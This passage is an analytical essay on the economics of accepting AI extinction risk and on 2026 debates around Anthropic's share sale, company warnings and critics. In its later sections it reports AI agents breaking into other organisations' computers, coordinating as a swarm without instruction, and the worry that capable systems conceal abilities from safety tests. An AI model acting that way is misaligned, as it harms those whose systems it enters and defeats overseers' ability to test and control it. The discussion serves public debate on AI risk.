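| Falls faster (curvature 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| Falls faster still (curvature 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

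In the logarithmic case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich the person already is. In the other two, well-being has an upper limit, so people who are already comfortable would risk their lives for little gain. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the loss in the first year is 12 per cent and the gain is 10, so the society should never start, whichever curvature is right. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". The answer is extremely sensitive to such choices, which is what he wanted to show.

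In a second model, the society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. With a curvature of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. Because of the ceiling, infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.1 per cent. If medical advances from the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the society should accept a 29 per cent risk of extinction, even with fast growth rather than infinite wealth. The ceiling does not limit the value of extra years of life, because people are accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

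Everyone in these models consumes the same amount and gains the same amount, so the number of people cancels out of the equations and one representative person can stand for them all. Jones does remark that poor people should be much more willing than rich people to take the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. But he does not consider what happens if the AI makes some people much richer than others. The models also have a single planner decide for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary that extends the calculation, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!"

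### Ninety-nine workers and an owner

A small example shows what an analysis based on a representative person can miss. The numbers are invented, but the two formulas for well-being follow from Jones's assumptions, with average American consumption today set to 1.

Suppose that being dead is worth 0 and that a person who consumes *c* has a well-being of *u*(*c*). If AI works, it multiplies the person's consumption by *g*. If it fails, which happens with probability *p*, the person dies. The gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − *p*) × *u*(*gc*) is at least *u*(*c*), so the largest acceptable risk is:

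*p* = 1 − *u*(*c*) / *u*(*gc*)

A worker consumes 1 unit, and AI would raise that by a tenth. An owner of an AI company consumes 100 units, and AI would multiply that by ten. With the logarithmic formula, *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, the worker's well-being would rise from 6 to 6.095, so she would accept up to a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe. The owner's would rise from 10.6 to 12.9, so he would accept up to 17.8 per cent. The same catastrophe would kill them both, but at any risk between 1.6 and 17.8 per cent, he should want to go ahead and she should want to stop him.

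Now put 99 such workers and one owner in a population of 100. An economist could describe them by their average consumption, or could add up the well-being of each person separately. The second column of figures uses the formula with a ceiling, *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*:

| Largest acceptable risk of death | 6 + ln *c* | 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Owner | 17.8% | 0.13% |
| "Representative human" with average consumption | 20.4% | 6.0% |
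| Planner who adds up everyone's well-being | 1.9% | 1.5% |

With either formula, the representative human accepts a larger risk than anybody in the population would. Average consumption starts at 1.99, close to the worker's level, and rises to 11.09, almost entirely because of the owner's gain. The representative human needs money almost as much as a worker does and has much of an owner's prospect of getting it, a combination that nobody in the population has. It would be a mistake to apply Jones's result to an unequal country by putting in its average income. Jones did not make this mistake, since averaging and adding give the same answer when everyone is identical.

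Suppose AI lowers wages, so that workers lose a tenth of their consumption instead of gaining a tenth. A worker should then refuse even a perfectly safe AI, because it would make her poorer. A planner who adds up well-being would refuse too, but the representative human would still accept a risk of 20.3 per cent.

Each worker's small gain enters the sum separately, so adding does not hide the conflict the way averaging does. But the planner still ends up with a single number. If the true risk were 1.8 per cent, the planner using the logarithmic formula would go ahead even though 99 people out of 100 would be better off refusing. The owner's gain would outweigh their tiny losses, which a utilitarian would accept as a reason to go ahead but the 99 might not.

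In the first column, the owner accepts more risk because his consumption would rise tenfold, not because he is rich. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, the worker would accept a risk of 27.7 per cent, well above the owner's 17.8, which fits Jones's remark about rich and poor. The second column is less favourable to critics of AI companies. With a ceiling on well-being, the owner already has 6.99 out of a possible 7, so he would be the most cautious person in the population and would not accept a risk of more than about one in 700 even for infinite wealth. Jones finds the logarithmic case unappealing because it would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, and he notes that a large literature in economics assumes that the value of extra consumption falls faster. Economic theory therefore doesn't imply that owners will always accept more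 risk. If real owners do, they must value extra wealth unusually highly, think the risk is small, or want something other than consumption.

### Ageing as the alternative

One reason AI founders might accept the risk is that they want to live longer. Smith points out that the rich and powerful have looked for a cure for death since at least Genghis Khan. He also notes that Dario Amodei has written of AI doubling the human lifespan to 150 years, after which further advances might let people live as long as they like. A man who expects to die within a few decades and doesn't care about the rest of the world might accept a 25 per cent chance of dying sooner for the chance of a much longer life. Smith thinks most AI founders care about other people and would like to make everyone immortal.

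Bostrom (2026) models this hope in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2013 he had valued a tiny reduction in extinction risk at a hundred million lives, but here he sets future generations aside and counts only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He argues that for them, superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

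In his simplest calculation, the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence worked, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the risk of extinction, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *p* must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure depends on nearly abolishing ageing, which nobody knows to be possible.

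People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer, though some of them would die in the meantime. If the risk is 50 per cent today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the average person should want to wait 9.4 years, according to the table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When we apply the same formula to other people, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13 per cent. Their interests conflict even if neither owns shares in an AI company.

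Bostrom discusses this conflict at length and concludes that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people. If a policymaker gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier still. In a note, he worries that decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick might keep postponing the launch, each time for reasons that make sense for them. This is the reverse of the critics' picture, in which a privileged few rush ahead at everyone else's expense.

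But poor people have more to gain only if they get the treatment. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch lowers everyone's death rate. Effective combination drugs for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but most of those who needed them in sub-Saharan Africa waited at least another decade. A worker with 40 years left to live who could not afford the new medicine would still have 40 years left after a successful launch, so in a model that counts only years of life she should accept no risk. Bostrom mentions that the people who launch superintelligence might take a disproportionate share of the "profits and glory", but he says that such questions fall outside the scope of his paper. Although he openly discusses the conflicting interests of young and old people, he takes for granted that the poor would get the treatment, which is what owners and workers would be fighting over.

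Bostrom's more elaborate versions give a less extreme answer. They discount later years and take into account that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. In many of the cases he tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation, and lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

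### Asking the other passengers

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing you and your family. Almost anyone would decline. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, observes that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might put at risk.

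Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, that the timing paper doesn't address consent. A reader had made a similar objection on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, and Bostrom answered that one can work out how each choice would affect people's interests without settling who ought to choose. He is right, and people need such an analysis before they can consent to anything. But the surgery analogy is misleading about consent, because a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, while superintelligence would be a single operation on everyone, including those who had refused it.

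Letting each patient refuse treatment works in medicine, but Häggström explains why the same rule does not work for projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, because one refusal among eight billion people would be enough to stop it. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which voters know about the danger and candidates campaign on it. In the reply to Bostrom, he requires the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

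The worker and the owner show that the risk a society accepts can depend on whether it decides by unanimity or by majority. Under the logarithmic formula, unanimity would limit the risk to the workers' 1.6 per cent. Under the formula with a ceiling, the limit would be 0.13 per cent, because the owner would veto anything higher. A majority vote would adopt the workers' limit under either formula. But majorities can also impose risks. In an ageing country, voters with ten or fifteen years left might choose to launch a machine, outvoting young people who would rather wait, and children would have no vote.

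People who consent to the risk of one AI release have not thereby consented to the risk of later ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, and Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. Voters would need to know the combined risk of the whole series before consenting to it.

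### Buying agreement

The owner could try to buy the workers' agreement. Under the logarithmic formula, a worker would accept a 5 per cent risk of death if AI raised her consumption by 37 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk if AI nearly doubled her consumption. If well-being has a ceiling, she would accept a 10 per cent risk only if her consumption tripled. No payment could make her accept a risk above 14.3 per cent.

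To double every worker's consumption instead of raising it by a tenth, the owner would have to give up 89 of the 900 units he stands to gain. Under the logarithmic formula, the workers would then accept a risk of up to 10.4 per cent instead of 1.6, while the owner's own limit would fall only from 17.8 per cent to 17.2. The transfer would not change average consumption, so the representative human would accept up to 20.4 per cent either way.

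Economists sometimes approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if no compensation takes place. In this example, however, the workers should take the gamble if the owner compensates them and refuse it otherwise. People who want AI's gains to go to the public often also want its development to slow down. Here the two aims conflict, because fairer shares can make a population more willing to run the risk. If a government paid every citizen a large dividend from AI, voters might become less keen on a pause.

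This is not irrational, and it may be a good bargain for the people who make it, but they need to be sure that the owner will pay. Ordinary liability law makes a company pay after it has done harm. After extinction there would be no court and no claimant, so compensation would have to reach people while they are alive, for being exposed to the risk. A promise to share the gains later is also weaker than a payment now, because by then the workers may have lost the power to strike, which would have helped them enforce the promise. They might accept a 10 per cent risk in return for double the consumption, survive, and still get only the original tenth.

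### Power, rivals and unknown odds

So far *g* has stood for everything a person might gain, but consumption is a poor measure of what some people want from AI. An owner whose well-being from consumption is already nearly as high as it can get may still want to make a government obey him or to be the person who built the machine. Only one company can be first, so this kind of status can't be made more plentiful, as food and medicine can. Adding power or status to the formula would raise the owner's acceptable risk without benefiting the workers, and a planner who counted them would have to decide whether to weigh the owner's power or status against other people's lives.

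The formula also assumes that refusing the gamble is safe. Smith thinks AI companies press on mainly because they believe someone less careful will build superintelligence if they do not. Suppose the owner expects a rival to go ahead anyway, with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone and no gain for the owner. Even with the ceiling on well-being, he should be willing to build first at a risk of up to 10.1 per cent, compared with only 0.13 per cent if the alternative were safe. The worker's limit would rise from 1.5 to 11.3 per cent. Belief in a race therefore raises the risk this owner will accept far more than greed does, and an enforceable agreement that stopped every company would return both limits to their original levels.

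The example leaves out future generations, since the worker and the owner each count only their own lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Many people are not selfish in this way. Bostrom allows that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but he suspects that such feelings roughly cancel out, because the young also love the old. That may be right about people alive now, but people not yet born cannot care about the living in return. Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out his concern for future generations. Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall, and that he was working out one part of a more complicated ethics.

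Jones found that concern for the future can either lower or raise the risk his planner would accept. Giving later years more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent (with a curvature of 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because the planner then counts a vast number of future people who would all live longer. Few people would accept such a high risk of extinction. Jones concedes that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse.

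Finally, everyone in the example knows *p*. In reality the worker might put it at 10 per cent and the owner at 1, and both might be guessing. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent, the formula treats that as 10, but it leaves out her option to wait and find out. Bostrom's last model includes this option. The true risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This does better than fixing a date in advance, provided, as he says, that the people in charge let the results change their decision.

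The owner's company would normally run those tests, and it would gain more than anyone else if the system passed. Häggström doubts that present tests could settle the matter even if run honestly, because developers cannot try every situation a system will meet and a capable system might conceal what it can do. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. In the example, they would have to convince 99 people who would gain a tenth more consumption and would be right to refuse a risk that the owner would gladly take.

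## Company warnings, share sales and a divided left in 2026

In November 2026, seven owners sold shares in Anthropic, an AI company whose prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That summer, AI agents had broken into other people's computers, and in September Anthropic's chief executive had asked the industry to slow down.

### From the break-ins to the White House

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to work independently, but hundreds of them found ways to communicate and began to act as a swarm, the economist Kaushik Basu writes in Mint. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations on their own during tests, according to a headline in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, also mentions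 a report that an OpenAI model had breached an Australian health system database.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. An essay in the British magazine Prospect recounts that Geoffrey Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, and that the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god".

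Within days Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for slower development, which Lennard (2026) noted with suspicion in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. In an essay quoted in Gulf News, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used it to work on alignment. Ten days after he published it, his company released a new version of its Opus model.

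On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The council is an odd place to speak for everyone, since only 15 of the UN's 193 member states sit on it and five of those can veto its decisions.

Donald Trump met Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives at the White House on 29 September, and six companies signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could take away a company's licence. The accord gives nobody that power, so the companies, having warned that everyone was in danger, would still decide for themselves how to respond.

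### What the break-ins changed

The incidents make it hard for sceptics to keep believing that these systems only rearrange words, or that an AI system acting against its makers' wishes belongs to science fiction. A program that breaks into another company's servers may well do it by predicting text, but the company has still lost control of its servers. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so describing the agents as having done it is not simply repeating a myth.

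Other doubts remain. The agents did not take over anything that people could not take back, and nothing they did shows that a machine could design a much more capable successor or would want to get rid of us. El Louadi's objections to those later steps are therefore unaffected. Hubinger's figure does not follow from the incidents either, since a count of break-ins is of little use in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

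The companies are also still responsible for the incidents. In many countries, a dog's owner is liable when it bites someone, even though the dog acted on its own initiative. Critics who insist that machines never act of their own accord therefore don't need that claim to hold the companies responsible.

### Reading the prospectus

On 1 June, three months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares in June, has 38 pages on risks out of more than 250.

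The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out that any company selling shares to the American public has to disclose what might go wrong. Investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, but they can hardly sue because the list was too long, so lawyers tend to include everything. Founders who feared extinction would have included the warning, and so would founders who thought the fear was nonsense but knew that their own head of alignment had publicly put the chance above 10 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the wording whether Anthropic is sincere or advertising.

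Anthropic's S-1 shows how the company describes the danger to potential investors. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" that advanced systems could threaten humanity if developers do not take proper precautions, particularly if somebody misuses or weaponizes the systems or lets them act with great autonomy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could. If talk of extinction attracts investors, Anthropic had good reason to use it in the filing, but it used less than its own staff had on social media. This is only modest evidence against the claim that such talk is marketing, because lawyers tone down boasts as well as fears.

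Anthropic's filing warns of harm to humanity, but the company wrote most of the 93 pages with buyers of its shares in mind. It warns, for example, that models might advance faster than it can make them safe, and that this could harm its business. It also warns that a serious accident at any AI company might bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that could hurt the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists taxes on AI among the risks too.

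A law that protected people from AI and a tax that shared out its gains would therefore both count as risks in this filing. The form requires this because both might cost shareholders money. Readers can thus find in a company's own filing the conflict of interests that critics say talk of "humanity" hides.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus, about the risks to everyone else. He recalls that investor prospectuses came out of the railway manias. The idea is attractive, but the second prospectus would help mainly if a regulator or legislature also read it and could refuse on the public's behalf. A prospectus works because investors who dislike the risks can keep their money, whereas a member of the public horrified by the second one would have no offer to decline.

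Anthropic names itself as a source of danger when it discusses weapons. It says its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and admits that developing more advanced models could raise the risk that they cause harm. In its sentence about existential risk, however, Anthropic doesn't specify who develops the systems or lets them run. The 2023 statement also omitted this.

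Anthropic's seven founders each owned about 240 million shares and sold 3,378,378 of them, according to the table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the final price of $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million for about 1.4 per cent of their shares and kept a stake worth almost $20 billion. Somebody who thought the company was all hype would want to sell more, but founders who sold a lot would frighten off other buyers, so the small sales don't prove much about their beliefs.

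The filing also acknowledges that AI's economic value may bring disruption like that of earlier technologies, but greater. Anthropic has committed $200 million, about a quarter of one per cent of what the share sale raised, to working with governments on the changes. The money is for studying the disruption and would not compensate people who lose their jobs.

Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. It gives this warning because a large claim could ruin the company, but the lack of coverage also means that victims might not recover losses beyond a certain size.

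### Who decides at Anthropic

The fourth question has the most complicated answer, because Anthropic separated owning its shares from controlling the company. It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff and the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
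| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide. The founders' ordinary shares give them about another 11 per cent of the votes. Public shareholders have votes too, but they can't win with them if the founders vote together. The L.A. Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says that public shareholders will have no voice at all, which is not strictly true.

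However, Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and they choose most of its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason.

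But humanity cannot enforce its side of the balance. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to make directors observe it, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, that is about 24,000 shares. A clerk who loses her job to Claude, Anthropic's model, has interests that the directors must weigh, but no right to take them to court if they weigh them badly. (She could still sue over an ordinary injury.)

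The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to thezvi. OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Altman in 2023 and failed, largely because the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal role in such a dispute, and many of them now own shares worth a great deal of money. They may well care more about safety than outside investors would, and some clearly do, but they also have much more to lose from a long pause than the clerk does.

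The founders' control is meant to protect the company's purpose from shareholders who want quick profits, and it may do so. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). This is sensible protection against one group with a financial interest. But it does not answer the objection that four founders should not have so much say over a danger to eight billion people, and neither do the founders' good intentions.

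Anthropic's conduct suggests how it makes the trade in practice. According to The Straits Times, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's research computing in one July week that it sampled. Anthropic tells investors that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. On thezvi's reading, it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate building better AI. In the example of the worker and the owner, this belief in a race raised the acceptable risk far more than greed did.

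### Did the warnings sell shares?

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. The offering raised $81.3 billion, nearly $2 billion of it for the founders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls it the largest share offering in history and reports that private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to bring the total above $107 billion.

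Richard Seymour's article for Jacobin is titled "AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch", and the size of the share sale might seem to prove him right. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into warnings. For instance, a critic who says that online adverts can control people's minds is repeating what advert sellers want their customers to believe.

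Criti-hype is a useful idea, and much writing about superintelligence is open to the charge, since most of the evidence for superintelligence comes from people inside the companies. The idea applies less well to the break-ins, because Hugging Face did not need to rely on a company's marketing to know that agents had got into its systems.

Share prices give little support to the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch. Lennard, who also suspects the executives, admits that AI stocks had fallen in the days of the September warnings. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimates to $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. They seem to have been thinking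 about profits and the state of the market.

Anthropic also had better advertising than warnings about extinction. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year before, which was enough to show investors that its product was powerful. The warnings were bad for business too, because they encouraged people to demand regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* lists a possible crackdown by a Democratic Congress among investors' worries.

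Years of hearing that AI might end the world could still have convinced investors that it must be worth a great deal, but nobody could see such a slow effect in a few weeks of prices. The sale does show that 93 pages of warnings did not put buyers off. Investors can believe in the danger and buy anyway, for much the same reason as the fictional owner, or they can treat the warning as boilerplate.

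### Critics who distrust the warnings

Lennard's main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, warnings of extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm that AI is already known to do. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines when the executives spoke. She also notes that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to be the same ones who would profit from investment in AI safety.

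A simpler explanation for the timing is that the September debate began with the resignation of Coxon, who had left the company. The debate's convenience also doesn't show that it worked as a distraction. Polls and experiments up to 2025 had found little sign of distraction, and the opposition that Lennard describes continued after September. Luccioni and LaCroix still called resistance to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lennard's point about who benefits is stronger. If governments respond to the warnings by funding safety research, much of the money may go to the companies, because they have the models and the staff.

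The Prospect essay focuses more on who counts as an expert. It criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says journalists take insiders seriously and put critics in a "sceptics box". This is close to a charge of depoliticization, in which a question about everybody's future is treated as one that only a few engineers can answer.

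The signatories of 1955 also pointed out that the men who knew most were the gloomiest. But their gloom rested largely on fallout, which scientists outside the weapons laboratories could measure. Outsiders have no comparable way to check Hubinger's 10 per cent, so Prospect is right that his job does not settle the matter. Still, his job does give him knowledge of how the models behave, which is a reason to make the companies show outsiders what he has seen rather than to ignore him.

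The essay is weaker on the machines themselves. It discusses whether AI is conscious and cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks fluent language misleads people into seeing awareness where there is none. He may well be right, but a machine doesn't have to be aware to be dangerous. The essay's own example, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without anyone thinking it was conscious.

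Prospect also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy and fears that if we build regulation around "a future fantasy, we lose sight of where the real power lies". Some regulators might, but a law about future dangers can still target companies. The Sanders and Casar bill is built around the danger of superintelligence and aims its heaviest penalties at companies.

### Critics who blame private control

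Other writers on the left thought disbelief had become a reflex. On the day the Coxon story spread, a writer at Talking Points Memo saw mostly left-leaning critics saying they didn't believe it. He shared their distrust of the companies and mocked the habit of announcing a personal estimate of the odds of human extinction, which nobody has a proper method for calculating. But he thought developers were building systems that often did things nobody intended, and that this was frightening enough. He asked readers to imagine a rogue AI seizing the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locking everyone out.

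The grid is a more useful political focus than extinction because it has customers, a regulator and owners, so people can work out who would lose heat or light and which company ought to pay. But the writer goes too far in calling extinction a "wildly unhelpful prism" even if the risk is very real. A government that planned only for a blackout might accept dangers that it would refuse if it took extinction seriously.

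The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* can serve as an argument in itself. If executives believe their own warnings, they ought to stop making the product, and if they do not, they are misleading the public. A critic can make this argument without first deciding whether the executives are sincere, whereas Seymour's version of the case requires that judgment.

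Executives have two ways out of the trap. They can say that the risk is tiny, as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might, but a company whose head of alignment puts it at 10 per cent can't say that. Or they can offer the usual excuse that someone worse would build the technology if they stopped, but this is again a reason for a law that stops every company. Current Affairs asks why we give "ruthless private companies" so much power over the human future. This is a good question, but a ruthless ministry could do the same damage, and the same objection applies to Lovely's slogan about capitalism.

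Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the government of India, takes the warnings seriously and explains the excuse with the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if none raced. He therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, and says the United States need not race even without one.

He thinks the more likely catastrophe is one caused by people, in which a handful of the very rich use their control of AI to set up a worldwide tyranny, which he compares to North Korea gone global. He proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He thus treats the danger to everyone as a reason to redistribute wealth, which the critics said talk of "humanity" would prevent.

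Under the share structure in Anthropic's prospectus, a wealth tax would not by itself change who decides what the company builds. Suppose a government taxed each founder's stake at 2 per cent a year, the price stayed at $83, and the founders paid by selling shares. Each would owe about $400 million in the first year and still hold about 82 per cent of their shares after ten years. The founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes, and it has hardly any value to tax because it gives no right to profits. The tax would, however, spread the gains and leave owners with less money for lobbying and private armies, which matters to Basu's argument.

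Basu also suggests that the world may be safer if several countries have powerful AI, because the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Rivals with their own AI might deter a tyrant who controls a powerful system, but the argument is much weaker if the danger is an AI that nobody controls. If five developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 per cent. People who fear tyranny and people who fear loss of control can therefore want opposite policies, even if both say that humanity is in danger.

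### Protest against "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix apply the charge to the protesters. They argue that "AI" can refer to a technique, a product, a data centre, or a superintelligence that does not exist, and that speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. In their view, people who march against AI as a whole therefore treat it as one powerful being, as the companies like to describe it, and lose sight of the firms and the particular systems.

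Posters at protests show surveillance cameras, killer robots and the amount of water that chatbots use, as if one thing were responsible for all three. In Montréal, somebody wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who has asked for stricter limits on AI companies than most politicians have. The graffiti targeted a building where people work on AI and missed the people who make the decisions about it.

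A speaker can depoliticize AI without mentioning extinction or humanity. For example, someone who says "AI is taking our jobs" leaves out the employer, just as the 2023 signatories left out the laboratories.

But a vague slogan can lead to a precise demand. The campaigners of the 1980s marched against "nuclear weapons" in general, but wanted particular missiles kept out of certain bases. The backlash against AI is similar. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction, which affects specific sites and their owners. A broad term like "AI" also lets an illustrator, a nurse and a farmer worried about his well join the same protest, which they might not do if each had to name a different company.

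Luccioni and LaCroix go further and claim that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word does not refer to one class of technologies. This is too strong, since medicines have no common chemistry and governments still regulate them as a group by defining what a seller has to prove. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act sorts systems largely by what people use them for.

Luccioni and LaCroix also call the public mood a moral panic, meaning an alarm out of proportion to the harm, and say that company leaders have fed it for profit. Whether the alarm is out of proportion depends on how great the danger is, so using the term takes a side on that question. Their account also fits Coxon badly, because they name chief executives, chief scientists and major investors as the main people spreading the fear, while Coxon was a junior researcher who was leaving his job when he set off the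 September alarm.
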